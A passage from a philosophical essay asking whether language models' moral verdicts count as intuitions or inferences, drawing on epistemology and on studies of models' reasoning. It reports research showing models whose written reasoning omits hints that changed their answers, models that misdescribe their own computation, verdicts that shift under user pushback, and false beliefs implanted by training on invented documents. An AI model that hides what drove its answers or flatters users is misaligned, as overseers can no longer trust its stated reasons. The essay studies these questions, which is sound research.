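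Lyons requires evidence to belong to the agent as well as to help cause the judgement, and further interventions could examine whether the evidence belongs to the model. Researchers could change the pattern that drives the verdict and see whether the model also changes its answer when asked if breaking promises is wrong. If it doesn't, the principle it states and the pattern that drives its verdicts may be separate, like the two forms of information about the Spanish passage. Researchers could also give the model a good argument that some promises don't bind, and see whether the pattern weakens and the verdict changes with it. Asking the model how it reached its verdict would be a poor substitute, since models can misdescribe even how they add two numbers.

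A principle that passed these tests would function much like a belief the model relies on. But intuitionists ask whether the verdict would lose its justification if the principle turned out to be groundless, and an experiment can only show whether the model would withdraw the verdict. A model might keep a verdict that had lost its only support, or withdraw one that never needed the principle.

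## Immediate answers, reasoned answers and the explanations models give

According to one simple proposal, a model's answer is an intuition if it comes at once and an inference if it comes after written reasoning. On this view, the model's "Yes" about Tom is an intuition if the user asks for no reasoning and the model gives none, but a conclusion if the model first writes that Tom made a promise and broke it.

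The proposal is easy to apply, at least when the developer doesn't hide the written reasoning. But it assumes that immediate answers don't rest on premises and that reasoned answers rest on the premises the model wrote down. The swap from Texas to California counts against the first assumption, because it shows that a model can use an intermediate conclusion without writing anything. The second could also be false, because a model might write an argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

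### Reflection tests

Psychologists use puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave on day 60, on what day was the cave half full? Many people say day 30, but the answer is day 59. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 new puzzles of this general kind to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4.

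People were right 38 per cent of the time and gave the tempting answer 55 per cent of the time. One of the larger GPT-3 models was right 5 per cent of the time and gave the tempting answer 80 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-4 got 96 per cent right and never gave the tempting answer. It usually wrote out some reasoning first, so the researchers also told it to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. Its score fell only from 95 to 88 per cent.

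Hagendorff and colleagues relate these results to the distinction between System 1 and System 2. They argue that a model can't deliberate while it produces a single word, so its immediate answers must come from something like System 1, while written reasoning works like a person's notepad. On this view, ChatGPT-4's short answers show well-developed intuitions.

In another experiment, they showed the GPT-3 model some solved puzzles before each new one. Its score on the doubling puzzles rose from 12 to 92 per cent after seven examples. But anyone can solve all of these puzzles by subtracting one from the total number of days, so the model may have picked up that trick without understanding doubling. A correct immediate answer might come from insight, from a calculation inside the network or from a trick, and we can't tell which from the score.

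The comparison with human error was also weak for models of that generation. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the models' wrong answers weren't the mistakes people typically make. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake most often, but in only 21.7 per cent of cases. These models are long out of date, but a tempting answer still doesn't show that a model answered without much thought. We have independent reasons to think this of a person who gives that answer, but would need separate evidence for a model.

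### Problems that models solve without writing anything

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) estimates the difficulty at which a model that must answer immediately gets half of maths problems right. It measures difficulty by the time a problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was about three and a half minutes. Greenblatt had the same model estimate the human times, so the figure is rough. Developers have released stronger models since.

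A student who worked on a problem for three and a half minutes wouldn't call her answer an intuition. If a model reaches the same answer without writing anything, calling the answer "immediate" may mean only that we didn't see any working.

But we shouldn't conclude that the model did three and a half minutes' worth of reasoning. A chess master can see at a glance a move that a beginner needs several minutes to find, and may see it because the position looks familiar. The time people take on a problem reflects how much work *they* need to do. A person needs about a second to judge Tom's case, so a current model has more than enough capacity in a single pass either to reason its way to a verdict or to recognise a familiar kind of wrong.

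### Moral verdicts with and without written reasoning

If models often reached different moral verdicts by intuition than by inference, switching reasoning on should change many of their answers. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested this with 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and policy dilemmas such as predictive policing. Five models judged each scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini.

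Switching reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because even in a single mode a model's three verdicts on the same scenario sometimes differed, in as many as 7 per cent of scenarios for some models.

Each model also had to say which ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties. Reasoning changed this label in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. The verdicts could still have been based on the frameworks, because different frameworks often support the same verdict. Both a utilitarian and a follower of Ross could condemn Tom, for example. The labels also varied between repeated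 runs in the same mode, in 4 to 22 per cent of scenarios, so they seem too unstable to be strong evidence of what the verdicts are based on.

The small number of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret because Claude hardly reasoned at all, which may be why its verdicts were stable. It wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote 2,639. Madur also points out that the classic cases were almost certainly in the models' training data. If a model condemns pushing the man off the footbridge because it has memorized what philosophers usually say, its verdict is neither an intuition nor the result of reasoning.

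Reasoning might matter more where the right answer is unclear. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Madur calls this result suggestive, because it wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The rise may also be partly an artefact, because Madur picked these scenarios for the models' disagreement, and some increase in agreement was therefore likely on a second try. On the other 79 scenarios, where the models had all agreed, agreement could only fall, and it did on four.

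van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found much larger changes. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. On 100 of the posts, each model either gave its verdict first and then explained it, or explained first and then gave its verdict. The two orders produced different verdicts in 22.8 per cent of cases.

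Explaining first changed verdicts about as often as an alteration that gave the model nothing new to think about, so the changes may not reflect the difference between an intuition and a considered judgement. In that alteration, the researchers kept the order the same but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally describe a model's task. This changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts. When they only repeated a question three times, the models were inconsistent about 8 per cent of the time.

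These rates are higher than Madur's partly because the models had more verdicts to choose from. Also, van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected the posts so that the four ways of assigning blame were equally common, and verdicts that blame everyone or no one are especially unstable.

Models built to reason at length were unstable too. Four of them changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions. Their verdicts matched across instructions 37.9 per cent of the time when their written reasoning showed them rechecking their conclusions under every set of instructions, and 76.2 per cent of the time when they never rechecked. Ambiguity in the posts, rather than the rechecking itself, probably causes the instability, since an ambiguous post gives a model more to recheck and also makes its verdict easier to change.

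None of this shows what any single verdict is based on. Someone who finds Tom's act wrong at first sight and then reasons her way to the same view may have had an intuition first and made an inference later, or she may have been relying on the same unspoken premise from the start.

### Whether written reasons are the model's reasons

A verdict is based on written reasoning only if the model gives it because of what the reasoning says. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model could base its answer on an argument it had just written even if the argument was unfaithful because it left out something else that influenced the answer.

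Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

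When a model leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the reasons it wrote can't be the whole explanation, but the model may still have inferred its answer. If it chose an answer because a professor favoured it, it may have relied on testimony, an ordinary premise that it didn't write down. A hidden influence on a verdict about Tom could likewise be a further premise, or it could be a mere cause, like Pryor's sunglasses.

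How often a model mentions an influence also depends on what the influence is. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. So a model's not mentioning a principle about promises is poor evidence that it didn't use one.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "Yes" when asked whether Tom behaved worse than Ann, and "Yes" again when asked in a new conversation whether Ann behaved worse than Tom. Each argument might look fine alone, but together they suggest that the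 model was inclined to answer "Yes" and found reasons to fit. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

Some experiments cut a model's reasoning short or put a mistake in it. If the answer rests on that reasoning, it should usually change too. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises work from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues found that models could often still reach the right answer after such changes. The answer may have been fixed before the reasoning began, which would make the reasoning a rationalisation. But a model might also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, or the reasoning might have been one of two routes to the answer, either of which was enough.

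Models can also settle on a moral choice early in their reasoning. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes tests in which models sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. In one test, OLMo-3 reasoned about the stakes before choosing what to do, but the researchers usually cut it off after 512 tokens and made it choose. On 16 scenarios, they also let it reason for up to 2,048 tokens, and the extra reasoning left its choice unchanged on 12 of them.

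Millière and Buckner report experiments in which the content and validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, and models sometimes performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Nobody can base a conclusion on nonsense as they would on a premise, so the text must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network more positions at which to compute, as the lists of numbers in Greenblatt's two-step questions seem to have done.

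Ordinary written reasoning may still be more than padding, since a model trained on nonsense may learn to use its text differently from one trained on sensible arguments. Testing whether the content matters requires comparing a relevant argument with irrelevant text of the same length. *Principled Under Pressure* also made this comparison. In some trials a model reasoned about the moral stakes before acting, and in others the same model used the same budget to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. In both models that had shown a gap between judgement and action, moral reasoning brought choices closer to judgements than restating did. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning.

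This is some of the better evidence that written moral reasons can affect what a model does because of their content. It concerns choices about how to act rather than verdicts on other people. It also doesn't show that the model treats the norm as a reason, since naming a norm might only direct the model's attention to features of the case it would otherwise have neglected.

### Carrying the one

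Models also explain their answers afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum's approximate size, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

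The explanation was false, but that doesn't make the answer non-inferential. Combining a rough size with a last digit looks more like inference than remembering that 36 + 59 = 95 would. A false explanation shows only that the model didn't use the process it described, not which process it used.

If someone asks a model why Tom acted wrongly, it will probably cite the importance of keeping promises. Many people give that reason in its training text, so it might give the same explanation whether it had applied a principle, responded directly to the details or recalled a similar story. We therefore shouldn't use the explanation to classify the verdict as inferential or non-inferential, even if the principle it cites is true.

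People also find reasons for moral verdicts after reaching them, as Haidt's interviews about Julie and Mark showed. An intuitionist can accept this. If someone's verdict had no premises and an interviewer keeps asking for some, she will understandably start looking for them. A poor explanation doesn't disqualify her intuition, and it shouldn't by itself disqualify a model's verdict either.

The comparison also fails because people and language models learn to describe addition differently. Most people learned to add and to describe what they were doing in the same lessons, so when someone says she carried the one, she usually did. A language model learned to describe addition from what people wrote about it, but training rewarded correct predictions, so it could develop its own way of adding. Nothing ensured that its description would match its method. With moral verdicts, too, a model has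 had far more practice producing the explanations people give than reporting what happens inside it.

The timing also differs. Haidt's participants had already judged the siblings before they looked for reasons. A model that reasons before answering hasn't yet produced its verdict, and what it writes becomes part of the input to every later pass. Even if the model was already leaning towards "Yes", a sentence it wrote to defend that answer could strengthen or reverse the leaning. So written reasoning can begin as a rationalisation and still affect the verdict.

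### Withdrawing a premise

We could test whether a model's verdict rests on a premise by giving the model a good reason to doubt that premise. If it does, the verdict should weaken unless something else supports it. This *defeat test* requires only control over the prompt, not access to the model's internals.

The most relevant research on moral verdicts adds considerations to dilemmas but doesn't remove them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for the sake of a good result. They then made the benefits of breaking the rule more explicit, described the suffering it would relieve more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. When the rule was to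 keep promises, each kind of change had an average effect of about 13 points, though the number of dilemmas varied by rule.

These models answered without written reasoning. Turning on written reasoning in two of them, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, changed the average effects by no more than 1.5 points, except that stating the benefits explicitly moved Qwen by 11.6 points instead of 17.5. So an immediate verdict can respond to considerations about as much as a reasoned one does, which intuitionists have no reason to deny. Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people to go with their gut feeling on 20 of the dilemmas, and the same kinds of change moved their verdicts by 8 to 12 points on average.

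A consideration that moves a verdict when someone adds it may keep its influence after they take it back. Suppose a user says that Tom's friend needed the book for an exam, and then explains that this was a mix-up and there was no exam. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the model condemns Tom strongly. We can measure how much of the exam's influence the correction removes:

share removed = [L(exam) − L(exam, then corrected)] ÷ [L(exam) − L(no exam mentioned)].

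Suppose L is 3 for the original story and 5 with the exam. If L returns to 3 after the correction, the share is 1, as it should be. If L falls only to 4.5, the share is 0.25, and the model still condemns Tom partly because of something it has been told is false.

The exam is a detail of the case, so this version of the test mainly shows whether a model responds properly to evidence. To find out whether its verdict depends on a general principle, we would have to discredit the principle and keep the details the same. That is difficult with promises, because the training data contains so much in favour of keeping them that a single argument may have little effect. If the model still condemned Tom, it might be responding directly to what he did, relying on another principle, such as one against taking advantage of a friend, or ignoring the argument.

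A second story could help to separate these possibilities. Suppose Mara steps on a blue tile in a temple, and the user says that the temple's rules forbid it. Nobody would find this wrong without the rule, so a verdict against Mara almost certainly rests on the rule. The user then explains that the rule was a tour guide's joke. If the model withdraws its verdict on Mara but keeps condemning Tom after an equally convincing argument against the general principle about promises, it can revise a verdict that has lost its support, and its verdict on Tom seems to have some support other than that principle. If it also keeps condemning Mara, we learn only that it is bad at revising verdicts that have lost their support.

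A change of verdict could mislead us as well. Models sometimes change their verdicts because a user pushes back, whether or not the user gives a reason. They can also react to how people present themselves. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, although what he had done was the same.

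A defeat test should therefore include a correction that shouldn't matter, such as that Tom's book was blue, not red, and state it as firmly as the relevant one. It should also put each version in a new conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier "Yes" would be part of its input, and the model might repeat the verdict only because it appeared earlier.

Even a model that passed with the right controls might not be inferring, because evidence can undermine intuitions too. If the user shows that people's reactions to stories about borrowed books are usually unreliable, someone who simply found Tom's act wrong should become less confident, even though she never used a premise about her own reliability. An inferred verdict should be especially sensitive to doubts about its own premises. The most informative result would therefore be a verdict that weakened when the user discredited one particular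 principle but not when the user discredited others just as convincingly.

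## Whether training stores premises or builds a skill

Suppose researchers ran the experiment on Tom's promise and found that the model used no principle about promises as a premise. A critic could still object that the model condemns Tom only because people have so often written that breaking promises is wrong. Any justification for the verdict would then belong to those writers, and the model would just be passing it on. This second-hand objection is about where the verdict came from, so it applies even if the model did nothing like inference when it answered.

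People learn their morals from others too. Parents tell children "but you promised" years before the children can explain what is wrong with breaking a promise. Intuitionists don't deny this. As Bedke reports, Ross allowed that some moral truths become evident to us only when we reach a certain moral maturity, and said that the data of ethics are the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people". If learning from others made a verdict second-hand, hardly any adult would have moral intuitions.

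This shows that education doesn't disqualify a verdict from being non-inferential, but education can either supply a premise or build a skill. A teacher can tell a pupil that the bird on the lawn is a dunnock, or train her until she recognises dunnocks herself. Once she can, she no longer has to take the teacher's word for it, although she would never have learned without the teacher. A child learns about promises partly by being let down, whereas a language model learns about them mostly from text. So we need to know whether training on that text stored premises in the model or built a skill.

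### Premises, testimony and recognition

Training may have given the model a belief that breaking promises is wrong, which it then applies to Tom. If the verdict's justification depends on that belief, the verdict is inferential, wherever the belief came from.

The model may instead have kept what people said without keeping who said it. Most of us know that Everest is the tallest mountain but couldn't say who told us. We can hold moral principles this way too. Bedke notes that someone can justifiably believe even a self-evident proposition on the basis of testimony. So even if Ross was right that the duty to keep promises is self-evident, a model that affirms it may only be repeating what it has read.

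Retained testimony explains the model's general statements better than its verdict on Tom. His story is presumably new, so nobody has testified about it. To judge him from what people have said about promises, the model must either use their claim as a premise or recognise his act as the kind they condemned.

The remaining possibility is that training built a capacity to classify cases. The human verdicts in the training text would then have shaped that capacity, as the teacher's corrections shaped the pupil's ability to recognize dunnocks, but they needn't be the model's evidence now.

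### Being told and being trained

Lyons contrasts two ways of learning that might help to tell a stored belief from a trained skill. He had to hear only once that David Bowie had died, and he would have learned the same thing by reading it in print or in Braille. Perceptual learning is much slower and narrower. People who practise judging the slant of lines in one quarter of their visual field get better at it only in that quarter.

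Lyons suggests that the slow kind of learning is slow because of how networks store information. Since every weight contributes to everything the network does, a network that learns to recognise cats and then trains only on mice will lose its ability to recognise cats. The remedy is to make small changes to the weights, repeat them many times and keep training on the old task.

Pretraining looks like the slow kind, because it changes the weights gradually over an enormous amount of text. Reading a prompt looks more like hearing about Bowie. On Lyons's contrast, what the model learned about promises in pretraining would be a subpersonal skill, while a claim in the prompt could be a premise.

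But one of Lyons's examples shows that slow learning can also produce a person's beliefs. He imagines a drunken, racist uncle who talks nonsense about where light comes from. Hearing it thousands of times won't affect what you see, because your visual system learns from exposure to light, not from what anyone says about it. If the uncle talks nonsense about ethnic groups, however, it may eventually prejudice you, and Lyons counts that prejudice as your own belief. Repetition was necessary only because your other beliefs made you resist the prejudice.

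This distinction is less clear for a language model, because pretraining exposes it only to text. The sentence "people should keep their promises" is both a claim about promises, which the model might come to accept, and a sample of how people write, which it learns to predict. We can't infer from the amount of repetition which kind of learning took place.

We can look instead at how the result behaves, as Lyons does when he asks whether a state persists when it conflicts with the person's other beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F). In one method, they put the claim in the prompt with persuasive supporting material. In another, they changed the model's weights by training it on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was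 true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Both methods affected more than the model's direct answers. For example, the model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the false claim influenced its estimates of related quantities. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually defended it. Telling the trained model that its recent training had included something false made only a slight difference. Training was less robust for very implausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

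So the slow method produced something that behaved more like a settled belief than the quick method did, the reverse of what Lyons's contrast suggests. This doesn't show that models can't acquire beliefs from a prompt, because all the claims were false and most of them contradicted what the model had already learned. A person who heard once that cakes bake at 450°F might not believe it for long either. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a more general weakness. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't fully solve a task that required using a structure they had picked up from the prompt, though there are stronger models now.

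Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual claims, so we don't know whether moral claims would behave the same way. If they did, some of what a model learns in training could be a premise, and it would be hard to maintain that all of it is a subpersonal skill.

### Whether training responds to reasons

Even a skill might involve premises. Jenkin argues in *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness* that some of what we learn to see is based on reasons, using chess as the main example. After looking at a board from a real game for five seconds, chess masters can reconstruct it far better than novices can, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are in random positions. Jenkin attributes the advantage to masters seeing groups of pieces, such as a double attack, as units, where novices see only separate pieces.

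On Jenkin's account, a chess master repeatedly sees pieces in certain positions while believing that a certain move is available, and over years of play her visual system gradually stores a rule connecting those positions to the move. Later, her visual system applies the rule to a new board and she sees the move. Jenkin argues that this perception is based on a reason, which consists of the positions of the pieces and the stored rule. If the master had learned that bishops move sideways, she would have stored different rules and would see different moves.

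Mere association wouldn't explain this as well. The master sees all the pieces at once, but her visual system groups only those that her beliefs about chess give her reason to group. Jenkin concludes that perceptual experiences of this kind can be justified or unjustified, as beliefs can.

That would be awkward for intuitionists. Bedke explains that intuitions are supposed to provide non-inferential justification because they can't be justified or unjustified themselves, so they can support a belief without needing support. If a moral education works like a chess education, a person's impression that Tom acted wrongly may be based on reasons they took in years ago, and a bad education could make the impression itself unjustified. Intuitions that nobody had to learn might face the same problem. Jenkin (2020) makes a similar argument in *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition* about the innate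 system that leads infants to expect objects to be solid and to move along continuous paths.

Lyons would disagree because he thinks an assumption inside a perceptual system isn't part of the person's evidence. Jenkin replies that a state can belong to both a subsystem and the person, just as a lecturer can belong to both a department and a university. This reply is more convincing for the chess player's rule than for the assumption that light comes from above, because the player's own beliefs helped produce the rule.

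Training a language model fits this pattern much less clearly. The learning has to respond to reasons that the *learner* has, so it isn't enough that different training text would have produced different weights. Jenkin points out that digestion responds to the fact that celery is fibrous, but nobody thinks digestion is based on reasons. At the start of pretraining the weights are random, so the model has no beliefs or experiences that could be its reasons for learning one thing rather than another.

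Later in training, a model may have something like beliefs, and there is some evidence that what it has already learned affects what it learns next. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on examples that agreed with reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones came to learn more from the reliable sources, as a sensible person would.

Other results look nothing like responding to reasons. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless facts about Hitler without naming him, and the model adopted a Hitler persona. The facts may have been good evidence of who they described, but they were no reason to talk like him. The model learned to do so anyway, because a text that fits the facts about someone is likely to continue in that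 person's voice.

A model's use of information in a prompt is closer to ordinary reasoning as Jenkin describes it. If a user explains that Tom's friend had told him to keep the book, a model can withdraw its verdict at once, as a baker changes her plans when she learns that her cousin only pretends to like rhubarb pie. But the prompt doesn't change the weights. In a new conversation the model will judge such stories as before, so the information hasn't trained its capacity to judge.

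### A city that the training data never named

Training can teach a model a fact that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places, including Paris, labelled only with codes such as "City 50337". Each place appeared in about 5,000 examples, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so that no single example revealed which place it was.

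The researchers then asked which city the code name stood for, without allowing any written reasoning. The models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use the answer to pick out a common food in the unnamed city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

In another task, models learned to predict flips of biased coins. A single flip is weak evidence, since one head favours a bias of 0.8 over 0.7 by only 8 to 7. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't very accurate when asked about the bias directly, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave 0.8 a consistently higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin. That difference was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8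 GPT-4 models.

Training seems to have combined the evidence, and the models probably didn't work these things out when they answered. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on both the cities and the coins. If combining the evidence was an inference, a model's moral verdicts might also be conclusions drawn during training from thousands of human judgements.

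Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such training changes inside a model. They trained small add-ons to Gemma 3 12B on tasks of this kind, including one in which the model always had to choose the risky option, or always the safe one. The add-on pushed the model's activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text, even when it was about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a single fixed vector to add to the model's activity instead. In the tasks about cities, they added it only where the code name appeared. The vector usually worked as well as the add-on or better.

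They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of the concept, such as caution or a particular city, and uses it for many purposes, so training only has to push the model toward it. That would explain why a model trained only on distances can also answer questions about food.

None of this requires anyone to have drawn a conclusion. The training algorithm only adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. Similarly, when a statistician fits a line to data, any inference about the slope is hers, not the line's. By the standards of Wright and Smithies, the model inferred that the city was Paris only if it believed the distances and they were its reason for thinking so. The experiments show that training made the model's answers fit the evidence, but that could happen even if the model had no reasons.

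### Ross's particular cases

On Bedke's reading, Ross held that we come to see that a moral principle is true through particular cases in which it applies. For example, we notice that breaking particular promises was wrong and eventually grasp that promises as such are binding. Models can do something superficially similar. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without labelling the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers. A model trained on enough verdicts about particular promises might likewise be able to state the duty behind them.

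But for Ross, the cases help someone understand the principle, and once she understands it she can see that it is true without counting them. He compares this to mathematics. A child may need to put two pairs of marbles together before she sees that two and two make four, but a thousand more marbles wouldn't give her any more reason to believe it. The models that learned about coins, by contrast, needed a lot of flips, and with different flips they would have learned a different bias.

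Researchers could train a model on examples that are wrong, such as thousands of stories in which people approve of broken promises. If the model came to approve of broken promises as readily as other models condemn them, its training would have made it follow the examples whether or not they were correct. That result wouldn't be conclusive, since a child with thoroughly corrupt parents might turn out the same way. If the model kept condemning broken promises, researchers would have to check that it wasn't just relying on what it had learned before this training.

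### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also start from an answer and look for the training documents behind it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two of Cohere's models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each of 5 million documents, they estimated roughly this quantity:

influence = log P(answer, if the document is in the training data) − log P(answer, if it is not).

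Training a new model without each document would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the effect of removing a document from how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions and, for each question, searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
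|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the maths questions, the influential documents tended to show how to solve that type of problem. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents always included some that explained the method in equations or code. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

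The study sampled only a small part of the models' pretraining data, so it may have missed some important documents. It also ignored posttraining and included no moral questions. Still, we could use the same method to study Tom's case. If the most influential documents were a few stories about people who kept borrowed books, the model would probably be relying on its memory of them. If thousands of documents about all kinds of promises each had a little influence, it would probably have learned something more general.

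This wouldn't tell us whether the model had learned a general premise or a general skill. Calculating a slope is a skill, but anyone who does it step by step is making inferences, and these models wrote out their steps. A document that states "breaking promises is wrong" could have a large influence because the model stored the principle, or because the document helped train it to recognise broken promises. Influence is causal, so a document can influence a verdict without supplying a premise for it, just as a teacher's corrections influence a pupil who now recognises dunnocks without them.

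### Whether a trained verdict could stop the regress

Intuitionists need some moral beliefs whose justification doesn't come from other beliefs, because otherwise the regress of reasons never ends. Beliefs retained from testimony can't play this role for moral knowledge as a whole. Lyons leaves open whether these beliefs rest on other beliefs about how reliable people are. Even if they don't, we can learn a moral truth from someone only if that person already knows it, so nobody would know it if everyone had only heard it from someone else.

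A trained capacity is more likely to provide non-inferential justification under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a model has beliefs, and training has given it a reliable and self-contained capacity to recognise wrongs, its verdict on Tom could meet Lyons's conditions for a belief that needs no support from other beliefs. The capacity would be reliable because of the people who wrote the training text, but the model wouldn't need any beliefs about them.

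The difficulty is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that people's verdicts on cases like Tom's are right 90 per cent of the time, and that a model agrees with them 95 per cent of the time, as often when they are wrong as when they are right. Its verdicts would be right in

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

of cases, so it would be somewhat less reliable than they are. A model could also do better than its teachers. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, and a model might learn to follow the majority. But people learn their moral views from one another, so their mistakes are far from independent. We also can't measure anyone's moral reliability without relying on some moral judgements. That doesn't trouble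 reliabilists, who think that a process has to *be* reliable, not that anyone has to have checked.

Huemer's principle sets a different condition for justification. If it seems to you that Tom acted wrongly and you believe it on that basis, you have some justification, whatever caused the seeming. Bedke points out that this would hold even if an evil demon were deceiving us about everything. A seeming that came from training on human text would therefore justify a belief no less than any other seeming, so the second-hand objection fails. But the model must have a seeming, and reliability can't substitute for one. The training studies don't show whether a model has seemings, since they measure its outputs.

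Many philosophers think that Huemer's principle is too generous. Jenkin gives the example of a runner who wants to win so badly that she sees her opponent cross the line behind her, although the opponent was ahead. It is odd to say that this experience justifies her belief that she won, and Susanna Siegel argues that in such cases a desire can weaken the support an experience gives. Posttraining could have a similar effect on a model. If the people who ranked its responses preferred the ones that took the user's side, Tom's act might seem fine to it whenever Tom asked.

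Huemer can answer that such a seeming no longer justifies belief once the subject learns where it came from. He distrusts intuitions that culture or self-interest may have shaped, and puts more trust in formal ones, such as the intuition that if Ann's life is better than Bob's and Bob's is better than Carl's, Ann's must be better than Carl's. A model that knows how developers trained it might therefore have a reason to doubt all its verdicts about promises. According to Bedke, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people are already in this position, because anyone who knows how easily bias and emotion distort moral judgement has to check her intuitions before trusting them, and after that her beliefs are at best inferentially justified.

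Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow dispute that last step. If you learn that the lighting in a shop may be tinted, you have a reason to doubt that a jacket is blue. When a shop assistant assures you that the lights are normal, you can again believe the jacket is blue because it looks blue. In the same way, a model might learn that its training had biased it towards users, and then find that the bias didn't affect stories about strangers. That discovery would remove a doubt about its verdict on Tom without becoming a premise for the verdict.
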